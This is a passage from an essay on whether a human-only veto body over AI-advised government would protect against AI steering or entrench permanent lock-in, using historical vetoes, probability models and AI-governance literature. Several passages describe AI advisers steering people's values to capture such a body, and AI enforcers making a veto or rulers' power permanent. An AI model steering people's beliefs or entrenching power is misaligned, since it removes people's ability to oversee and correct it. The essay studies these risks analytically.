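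The legislature did not override him, and another governor vetoed a similar bill in 1921. Pennsylvania never enacted such a law, although doctors at one institution there sterilised some residents without legal authority.

Pennypacker did roughly what supporters hope an unassisted body would do. Without special training, he rejected a conclusion that experts had recommended and a legislature had accepted. But he was lucky that the experts' proposal was a bad one. A governor with the same distrust of specialists might have vetoed compulsory vaccination.

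Oregon's governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1909. In 1913 the legislature passed another, aimed at habitual criminals and people it called moral degenerates and sexual perverts, and a new governor signed it. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum before the law took effect. That November, voters rejected it by about 53,000 to 42,000.

Oregon's voters had stopped the sterilisation law for just over three years. In 1917 the legislature passed a new one that also covered patients in state institutions, and this time nobody forced a referendum. A court struck it down in 1921, and the legislature replaced it in 1923. Estimates of how many people were sterilised in Oregon range from about 2,300 to 2,650. The state abolished the board that ordered the operations in 1983, and its governor apologised in 2002.

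Oregon's voters could stop a law only if someone organised a petition each time. Supporters of sterilisation lost in 1909 and 1913, but they needed to win only once. Vermont followed the same pattern more slowly, with a veto in 1913 and a nominally voluntary sterilisation law in 1931.

### Is a veto worse when the people affected have no vote?

Enslaved people, Swiss women and foreign residents had no say in the refusals that hurt them. If this exclusion distinguished harmful vetoes from other vetoes, founders could check for it in advance. The table adds two more American cases to test the idea.

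| Who refused, and what | People most affected | Could they vote on it? | How long the refusal held | Common view today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, limits on the spread of slavery | Enslaved people | No | About 16 years | Harmful |
| US Senate, the Texas treaty | Enslaved people | No | Under 9 months | Helpful |
| Swiss men, votes for women | Women | No | 12 years | Harmful |
| Swiss local voters, citizenship | Foreign residents | No | Until 2003 in many places | Harmful |
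| Governor Pennypacker, sterilisation | People in institutions | No | Permanently | Helpful |
| Oregon voters, sterilisation | Prisoners and others | Some of them | Just over 3 years | Helpful |
| State legislatures, limits on child labour | Children | No | 14 years | Harmful |
| Maine voters, same-sex marriage | Same-sex couples | Yes | 3 years | Harmful |

Whether the people most affected had a vote does not separate the harmful refusals from the others. They had no vote in four of the five harmful refusals, but they also had none in Pennypacker's veto or the vote on the Texas treaty. Groups without a vote are easy to mistreat, whether by a new law or by the refusal to change an old one. Digital minds would have no vote in an unassisted body, so they would need protection, but we can't infer from this whether the body's veto would provide it.

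Giving people a vote doesn't guarantee a good result either. In 2009 Maine's legislature legalised same-sex marriage, and opponents challenged the law through a procedure the state calls a people's veto. Gay and lesbian citizens could vote, but they were a small minority, and the law lost by 53 per cent to 47. Voters reversed the decision in 2012. Anyone who still opposes same-sex marriage will think the 2009 vote was the helpful one, so the last column depends heavily on the moral views of whoever fills it in.

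A better guide to whether a veto helped or harmed is what the blocked change would have done to people without power. Vetoes helped when they stopped the Texas treaty and the sterilisation laws, which would have imposed new burdens on these people. Blocking women's suffrage, citizenship, same-sex marriage and limits on slavery was harmful because those changes would have lifted a burden they already bore.

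Child labour is an exception. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let it limit or ban work by anyone under 18. Three-quarters of the states had to ratify it, and too few did, partly because farmers and manufacturers campaigned against it. The amendment would have restricted what children could do, yet most people now think it would have helped them. In 1938 Congress restricted child labour anyway through an ordinary law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

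Using the guide also requires knowing what counts as a burden. A law against deleting digital minds would lift a terrible burden from them if they can suffer, but would only burden their owners if they can't. A steered council and an honest one would both describe their proposals as relief for a powerless group.

Knowing who gains from a refusal sometimes helps identify a harmful one. Slaveholders and factory owners protected their income, and Swiss men kept all the votes for themselves, while Pennypacker had nothing to gain. But Swiss villagers who rejected Turkish applicants and Maine voters who rejected same-sex marriage gained very little. Barring people with a financial stake from an unassisted body would remove one common cause of harmful refusals, but it would not remove prejudice.

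We also can't use the table to estimate how often vetoes do harm. We know of all eight refusals because later generations formed a strong opinion about the outcome. Helpful vetoes are probably easier to forget, since a law that never took effect leaves no victims to remember it. Some harmful vetoes may be missing too, because if a society refused a moral reform so firmly that nobody there ever came to favour it, its historians would not list the refusal as a mistake.

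### How the refusals ended

Veto holders changed their minds in only two of the harmful cases, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage. Courts ended the ballots on citizenship and the holdout in Appenzell Innerrhoden, Congress found another route around the child labour vote, and the slave states' veto ended in war. Supporters of annexation and sterilisation used such routes just as readily to get around helpful vetoes.

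People may also weaken the veto itself. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, compared 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 and found that institutions were more likely to lose powers or disappear if they greatly restricted what governments could do. An unassisted body that vetoed too much might not last if someone else could reform it. If reform needed the body's own consent, its members, like Swiss men in 1959, would be voting on whether to give up some of their own power.

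## When would delay turn into permanent lock-in?

Swiss men held a veto over women's suffrage throughout the 1960s, and the reform passed in 1971 because enough of them had changed their minds. An unassisted body could hold its veto for much longer and still let most good reforms through eventually. A reform would stay blocked permanently only if the members' opposition never changed and nobody could take their veto away.

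Suppose the council and the legislature have a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to protect digital minds in any decade. If nobody else has to consent, the average wait is 1/0.2, or five decades. If the unassisted body approves half of what they agree on, the chance falls to 10 per cent a decade and the average wait doubles to ten decades. Owners could delete digital minds for another fifty years on average, which is a serious loss, but the reform would almost certainly come. The chance that it fails 100 decades in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

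If the members would refuse whatever they learned, the chance of reform is zero in every decade and the delay is permanent. For a long time, outsiders couldn't tell this case from one in which reform was possible but hadn't happened yet. If they start by putting the chance of fixed opposition at 10 per cent, they should raise it to 24 per cent after one century without reform, 48 per cent after two and 96 per cent after five.

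Delay can also become permanent if opposition hardens. Suppose a reform has a 10 per cent chance of passing in the first decade, and that chance halves every decade. It never reaches zero, but the probability that the reform never passes is about 81 per cent. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of its starting value and so on, the reform is certain to pass eventually, but there is a 59 per cent chance that it will not have passed after 1,000 years.

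Delay is less likely to become permanent if other people can abolish the veto. If they have a 2 per cent chance of doing so each decade, the veto has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if its holders never stop opposing change.

### Getting used to waiting

Hanson gives a reason to expect opposition to harden, though he criticizes the long reflection as a whole and doesn't discuss a human-only veto. He observes that many small choices, made by people with similar wants and expectations, add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called world government.

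People living under a long moral reflection would get used to a static world in which everyone discussed values and little else changed. Many would come to see this as proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, and it might go on forever.

In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this sort of argument a straw man, because he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps and let other change continue. He also expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

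Goldstein and Salib doubt that radical change is so easy to separate from ordinary change. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for changes on that scale would have to prevent them in the meantime.

Ord's reply weakens the part of Hanson's argument about habit, because people whose lives keep changing are less likely to see change as improper. It doesn't affect the last step, which depends only on who must agree before the arrangement can end. If an unassisted body's veto couldn't be abolished without that body's consent, the body would be the small group Hanson describes, even if the society around it kept changing.

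Other readers of Hanson replied that humans lived in nearly static societies for most of their history, so a static world might suit them better than he supposes. If so, people would find it easier to prolong. Another reply was that an endless reflection would be better than extinction caused by AI, a severe drift in human values or a future of extreme suffering. That may be true, but it doesn't justify a rule that makes the reflection hard to end.

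Pressure for reform could also fade because a reflection that began only once the world was safe might produce fewer people devoted to moral causes. A reader of *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay that warns against halting growth, suggests that people often devote themselves to such causes out of desperation at the state of the world. The treatment of digital minds could still make some people desperate, but the minds themselves could campaign only if their owners allowed it.

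### How AI could make a block last

No human institution has yet kept one set of values in force forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain why this record may be a poor guide to the future. Stable regimes have fallen or changed their values because foreign powers invaded, leaders died and their successors thought differently, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers joined rebellions. AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person might remove each of these causes.

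An institution could store its founders' values in digital minds and ask those minds what the founders would have thought about each new question. Copies in many places, with standard error correction, would keep the record intact for millions of years. If the minds that ran the institution began to drift, it could consult a fresh copy of the original instead, or take a majority vote among many copies. A very cautious institution might forbid any reasoning that could change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

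Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

The members of an unassisted body couldn't consult stored minds without breaking their own rule. But its founders could have AI systems enforce the veto by stopping anyone from adopting a change the body had refused. The veto would then be impossible to remove, even though the members would still deliberate without AI. Founders who greatly feared steering would have the strongest motive to do this, since they would expect steered people to try to abolish the veto.

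AI enforcers that protect the body's veto could also protect the voters' right to end it, just as reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

Even a veto that only slows reform makes lock-in more likely, because it gives other causes of lock-in more time to act. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will probably end up in one. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent a decade, and that lock-in would make present law on digital minds permanent. Without the unassisted body, reform has a 20 per cent chance each decade, and the probability that lock-in comes first is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the body cuts the chance of reform to 10 per cent a decade, that probability rises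 to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Lock-in can also become permanent without anyone planning for it. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years, but they could use that time to secure it for another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40. He adds that a group could also hold on to power first and fix particular laws or values later.

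Suppose rulers have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. Their chance of surviving ten stages, which total more than 10,000 years, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If every stage lasted ten years, they would have to survive more than 1,000 stages to last that long, and their chance would be practically zero.

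An unassisted body could follow the same path by bargaining. It might approve a modest law on digital minds if the council gave the body's members longer terms, then approve the next law in return for control over who replaced them. Each deal might look reasonable to people who wanted the reform.

MacAskill also sees a hopeful version of this process. A country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed another month, and then take several more. A global convention might write a constitution that lasted only a year, to give people time to write a better one. People who knew more than anyone does now would then decide how long to wait.

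One reader objected that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer would be a gradual form of lock-in. The same reader noted that rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, while people who are reflecting may change their aims, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. Much depends on the default when people disagree about whether to continue. If the pause ends unless everyone renews it, any one person can stop it. Hanson fears the situation where it continues unless everyone agrees to end it, so that a single person can keep it going.

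### Does lock-in need someone in charge of everything?

Goldstein and Salib think the danger is smaller than Finnveden and colleagues suggest. The argument that lock-in is feasible assumes a "dominant institution" that no rival can challenge economically or militarily, and no such institution has ever existed. Goldstein and Salib therefore treat lock-in as mainly a political question. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from becoming dominant, and it is unclear why people who enjoy these protections would give them up.

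They also value democracy because it corrects mistakes. Voters can remove a government if they can tell that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best, so every policy stays provisional.

Finnveden and colleagues assumed a dominant institution to show that permanent stability is possible in at least that case, but they did not say that lock-in requires one. They think the world's values might also settle on their own if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age, and AI systems served every goal equally well.

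A human-only veto could also weaken the protection that Goldstein and Salib rely on. Voters who saw that the law on digital minds was causing great suffering could replace every legislator and still face the same veto. Separated powers prevent one body from dominating the others partly by letting each block change.

The unassisted body would not be dominant itself, since it would have no army, couldn't initiate anything, and would depend on other people to obey its refusals. If only one country had such a body, its neighbours could protect digital minds and everyone could see the results. Goldstein and Salib argue that avoiding unwelcome moral arguments has drawbacks, because a visionary who retreats to the desert to escape them may die there without followers. A country that refused good reforms might similarly lose people and business to countries that adopted them.

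A veto over all of humanity would leave no outsiders who could force a change. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan, by contrast, almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But an enforcer strong enough to uphold a veto worldwide would be close to the dominant institution that Goldstein and Salib consider unlikely. Whether delay becomes permanent may therefore depend more on how much of the world a veto covers than on how stubborn its holders are.

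Supporters of human control often reply that giving power to AI would be the irreversible step. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving power with humans could also be irreversible, since humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious that humans who may later hand power to AIs are a safer choice than AIs who may later hand it back. The essay recommends a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that would let people take back control.

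Other people can outvote, outlive or overthrow humans who cling to power. AIs able to run a civilisation might be able to prevent any of this, but so might humans with loyal AI enforcers. If the enforcers are as reliable as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, keeping a human veto would do little to prevent lock-in and would mostly affect whose values are locked in.

### Old members or new ones?

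The members' opposition might change because they are persuaded or because other people take their seats. Sociologists disagree about how often people are lastingly persuaded. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) contrasts two accounts. On the active updating account, people revise their views when they learn something new, and the revision lasts. On the settled dispositions account, each person has a fixed baseline, and passing influences move their answers away from it temporarily.

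Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared these accounts in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey put to the same Americans several times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change they found seemed to be temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people, and somewhat more likely on high-profile issues and public behaviour than on private attitudes. They concluded that the settled account fits better but that a theory of cultural change needs both.

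If adults seldom change their minds for good, societies change mainly because the young replace the old. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change in American views on interracial marriage to this replacement. The figure depends partly on the statistical model. Birth year and survey year together determine a person's age, so no data can fully separate the effects of ageing, living through particular events and belonging to a generation.

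Persuasion can sometimes shift opinion faster than generational replacement can. Support for women's suffrage among Swiss male voters rose from about 33 to 66 per cent in 12 years. If people vote for about 50 years, roughly a quarter of the electorate is replaced in that time. Even if every man who left the electorate had voted no and every man who joined it voted yes, support would have reached only about 57 per cent. Some men must have changed their minds, as the American study would lead us to expect on such a prominent question.

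Founders who wanted to avoid permanent opposition would be unwise to rely on persuasion alone. Suppose the unassisted body has nine members, all with ideals at −1, and one seat changes hands every four years. The newcomers grew up among digital minds and have ideals at 5. Under simple majority rule, the body will start approving protection when the fifth newcomer arrives, after 20 years. Requiring six votes would lengthen the wait to 24 years, and requiring all nine would lengthen it to 36. If the original members never leave, they may block protection forever.

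But the newcomers may be at 5 because AI tutors steered them there, in which case the same 20 years would give the advisers control of the body meant to check them. Replacing a member every year would end a bad block after five years, but it would also let the advisers steer a majority in that time. Permanent membership would prevent this takeover but preserve the founding generation's values. No term length avoids both problems, because turnover brings in whatever younger people believe, whether for good reasons or bad.

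The founders could reserve seats for people who grew up before AI advisers were common, but none of those people would be left after a lifetime. They could recruit from communities that avoided AI, but those communities' traditions would then bind everybody else. They could let departing members choose their successors, but this might preserve the old values almost as well as permanent membership.

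A cure for ageing could turn a long delay into a permanent one if members of an unassisted body had secure seats for life. Finnveden and colleagues report Bryan Caplan's argument that the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also report Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But dictators can lose power in many ways besides dying, and death might be the only way a member of such a body would lose it.

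### Building in a way out

Neither persuasion nor turnover can be relied on to end a block, so founders might add a rule that could. They could use Tsebelis's model to see what different rules would allow, although he did not use it this way.

Suppose the law is at 0 and the council at 6, as before. The legislature has nine members with ideals at −2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so under simple majority rule it behaves like one legislator at 4. The council, the legislature and the unassisted body must all consent to a change in any of the rules below.

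| Rule | Possible new laws if the body is at −1 | Possible new laws if the body is at 1 | Who would probably block the rule's repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | None | 0 to 2 | The unassisted body |
| Absolute veto, with a right to make counter-proposals | None | 0 to 2 | The unassisted body |
| Veto that six of the nine legislators can override | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | The council and the legislature |
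| Veto that has expired | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | The council and the legislature |
| Present law lapses, and the default is 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | The council |

The last column is a reason to settle these rules at the start. Founders who created an absolute veto and planned to add an override later would need the consent of the body holding the veto. If they included the override from the beginning, the council and the legislature could protect it.

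A right to make counter-proposals doesn't add to the laws that all three players would accept. Its main use is to stop a misunderstanding from looking like fixed opposition. If the council kept proposing a law at 6 and a body at 1 kept refusing, outsiders might conclude that the body's members would never accept anything. With the right to counter-propose, the body could propose a law at 1, which both the council and the legislature would accept.

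Members could also look for a package that covered more than one question. Suppose a second number measures the protection of farmed animals, and the ideals are (6,1) for the council, (4,1) for the legislature and (−1,4) for the body. They cannot agree on any change on digital minds alone. But all three prefer a law at (1,1) to the present (0,0), because the body cares enough about animals to accept some protection for digital minds in return.

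The body would keep its full veto under this rule, but its members would no longer be limited to blocking laws. Owners or advisers who influenced the members could use the body to promote laws as well as to stop them. The members would also have to draft proposals on difficult subjects without AI.

An override does more to prevent lock-in. If six of the nine legislators could override the body's veto, the legislature and council could together pass any law up to 6, and the veto would matter only for laws between 6 and 8. But the override would weaken protection against widespread steering. Suppose AI advisers move every legislator's ideal up by 3. Six legislators would then accept anything up to 12, which is also the council's limit, so the body could block nothing the council wanted. If an override required eight votes, the limit would be 2 before the steering and 8 after it. An override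 weakens the veto most when advisers have persuaded nearly everyone, which is when a human-only veto would be most useful.

The founders would also have to decide whether the override applied to the rules themselves. If it did, six legislators and the council could abolish the body. A milder rule would only let the body delay a law, perhaps until voters had elected a new legislature.

An expiry date limits how long the veto can block reform. If the veto lasts 30 years and the members refuse everything, the average wait for reform is those 30 years plus the usual 50, or 80 years in total, whereas without an expiry date it would be endless. But society also loses the veto's protection on a known date, whether or not the danger has passed. Advisers who wanted a particular outcome could wait for that date, and they would probably be more capable by then.

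The effect of an expiry date depends on who can renew the veto. If the body could renew it alone, the date would not limit the body's power. If the council and the legislature had to agree, a steered council would let the veto lapse. A newly chosen group of unassisted people might be a better judge than either because they would have no seats to protect, though they too would have grown up with AI.

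Laws that lapse unless people renew them would put pressure on the body without removing its veto. Forethought suggests that the period could be measured in years or in computation. A period measured in computation might suit AI systems that do decades of human thinking in a week. It would suit an unassisted body badly, because its members would have less time to consider each renewal as AI got faster.

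The effect of a lapse depends on what replaces the old law. If the default is also 0, a body at −1 can still refuse everything. But if courts stop enforcing ownership of digital minds altogether when the property law lapses, the default is 10. The council prefers 10 to 0, so it won't renew the old law. All three players would accept anything between 2 and 10, and if the council makes the proposals, it can get its ideal outcome of 6. The body could no longer keep the current law in place by vetoing changes. If the advisers had steered the council or helped write the default, the lapsing rule would have given them an outcome that an absolute veto would have blocked.
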